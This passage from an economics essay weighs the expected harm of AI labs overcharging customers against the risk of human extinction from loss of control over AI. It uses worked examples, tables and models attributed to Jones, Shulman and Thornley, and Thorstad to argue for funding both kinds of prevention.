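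Defenders of the larger numbers can reply that the danger may be temporary. If people learn to control AI and the risk stays low for good, surviving the next few decades could be worth far more than Thorstad's models suggest. Other philosophers deny that creating additional happy people is a benefit. On that view, the figure would stay at 1 in 41,000.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to set this dispute aside. They say the appeal to future generations "overshoots", since it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They argue that the interests of living people already justify spending much more on prevention. Thorstad's criticisms don't apply to that argument, because it doesn't depend on how many people will be born.

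### Who bears each loss

A dollar usually matters more to a person with little money, so a transfer from customers to shareholders can do harm even if no money is wasted. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to everyone. On that assumption, $1 is worth 90 per cent less to someone who lives on $500,000 a year than to someone who lives on $50,000. The share of the $333 billion that counts as harm therefore depends partly on who pays the higher prices and who owns the labs.

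The same assumption affects how much danger people would accept for growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone.

| How extra income affects well-being | Years to run the AI | Rise in living standards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same percentage gain always matters equally | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
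| Gains matter less as people get richer | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Gains fade faster still | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not run the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones adds that poor people have more to gain from growth and so would accept more risk than rich people. A worldwide decision to take the risk or avoid it would therefore impose one group's preference on the other.

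The labs themselves would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. A company worth $1.75 trillion can lose no more than that, which is about 0.05 per cent of the $3,400 trillion in the example. Its shareholders would die too, but so would everyone who had no say in its decisions. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues saw a similar imbalance across AI risks, judging users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for acting. Overcharged customers can at least bargain or complain.

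### What irreversibility adds

Expected harm also leaves out the value of being able to change course. Suppose a new AI system is worth $10 trillion if it is safe, but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of $100 trillion. Waiting a year to test it costs $1 trillion.

| Decision | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Release now | $4.5 trillion |
| Wait for a test that detects every unsafe system | $8.5 trillion |
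| Wait for a test that detects half of them | $6 trillion |
| Wait and learn nothing | $3.5 trillion |
| Release now, if people could repair any failure for $2 trillion | $9.4 trillion |

Waiting is better here because the loss is permanent and the test is informative. If either condition were missing, releasing the system at once would be better. That supports Amodei's view that a slowdown is worthwhile only if researchers can use the time. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that society can gain by delaying the adoption of a powerful technology when its harms are hard to reverse. An extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth that doesn't depend on deploying advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

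Delay can cause permanent losses too. If AI leads to cures for major diseases, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during a pause. In Jones's model, longer lives are the main benefit that might justify a large risk of extinction, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does.

Overcharging is less urgent. A government that waits a year to see whether lock-in is spreading allows about a year's worth of harm but can still act afterwards, though switching may cost companies more by then.

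### The value of further effort

A huge threat that nobody can reduce is a poor use of money. Jones's 2025 paper separates the size of a threat from the good that further effort can do. If s is the share of income that society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, then

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With δ at 1 per cent, V at 180 and η at 0.01, society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income. If η is zero, it should spend nothing, however severe the threat.

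Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks of extinction from 0 to 2 per cent. On average, the best level of spending to reduce the risk was 8.1 per cent of national output every year, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The average depends on guesses about how much extinction risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

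Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They propose spending up to $400 billion over a decade to guard against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and think this would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with cautious assumptions, they value that reduction at $646 billion to Americans alone. But the 0.1 points are their own judgement, and most of the money would go towards pandemics. They suggest only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so their result is weak evidence of how much good a much larger AI budget would do.

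The effect of measures against overcharging is easier to check than the effect of safety programmes. Suppose a right to switch suppliers costs $1 billion a year to run and reduces the lost value in the example by a tenth, saving $8.3 billion. An economist could check its effect by comparing prices before and after it came into force. A safety programme with the same budget would do as much good if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by about 1 in 400,000. The programme might easily achieve that, but no experiment could confirm that it had.

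### One worker and one society

A freelance programmer who spends $6,000 a year on AI tools at the same 50 per cent overcharge overpays by $2,000 and loses about $500 from use she gives up. If she values her life at $10 million, loss of control is the larger threat to her when its chance of killing her in a given year is above 1 in 4,000. For a founder with a 10 per cent chance each year of losing a $400,000 business to a supplier's competing product, the threshold is 1 in 250. The AI specialists' figure is about 1 in 2,600, which makes loss of control the larger threat to the freelancer and the supplier the larger threat to the founder.

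Their best use of time may not follow that ranking. The freelancer could save much of her $2,500 by spending two days a year making sure her tools work with several models. She could do little in that time to change her chance of dying from AI. An engineer at a lab may have more influence. If the engineer's work cuts the yearly risk of extinction by one in a billion, the benefit is worth one cent to the engineer but $3.4 million to all Americans together. People who consider only their own interests will therefore do too little about the shared risk.

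For society as a whole, the illustrative figures give these yearly totals.

| Source of harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Overcharging, lost value only | $83 billion |
| Overcharging, with the whole transfer | $417 billion |
| A $300 billion incident with a 5% yearly chance | $15 billion |
| Extinction at 1 in 20,000 a year | $170 billion |
| Extinction at 1 in 2,600 a year | $1.3 trillion |

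Nearly all the expected harm from loss of control comes from extinction, which has no precedent, rather than from larger versions of incidents that have already happened. A government that doubts the extinction estimates would put overcharging first, while one that accepts even the superforecasters' low figure would have to decide how much of the transfer from overcharging to count as harm. Either government should fund each kind of work until another dollar would do more good elsewhere, rather than spend its whole budget on the larger threat. A right to switch that saves $8.30 for every dollar it costs could easily pass that test even if extinction were much the larger threat, especially if AI companies paid for it through a levy and the budget for safety research stayed the same.
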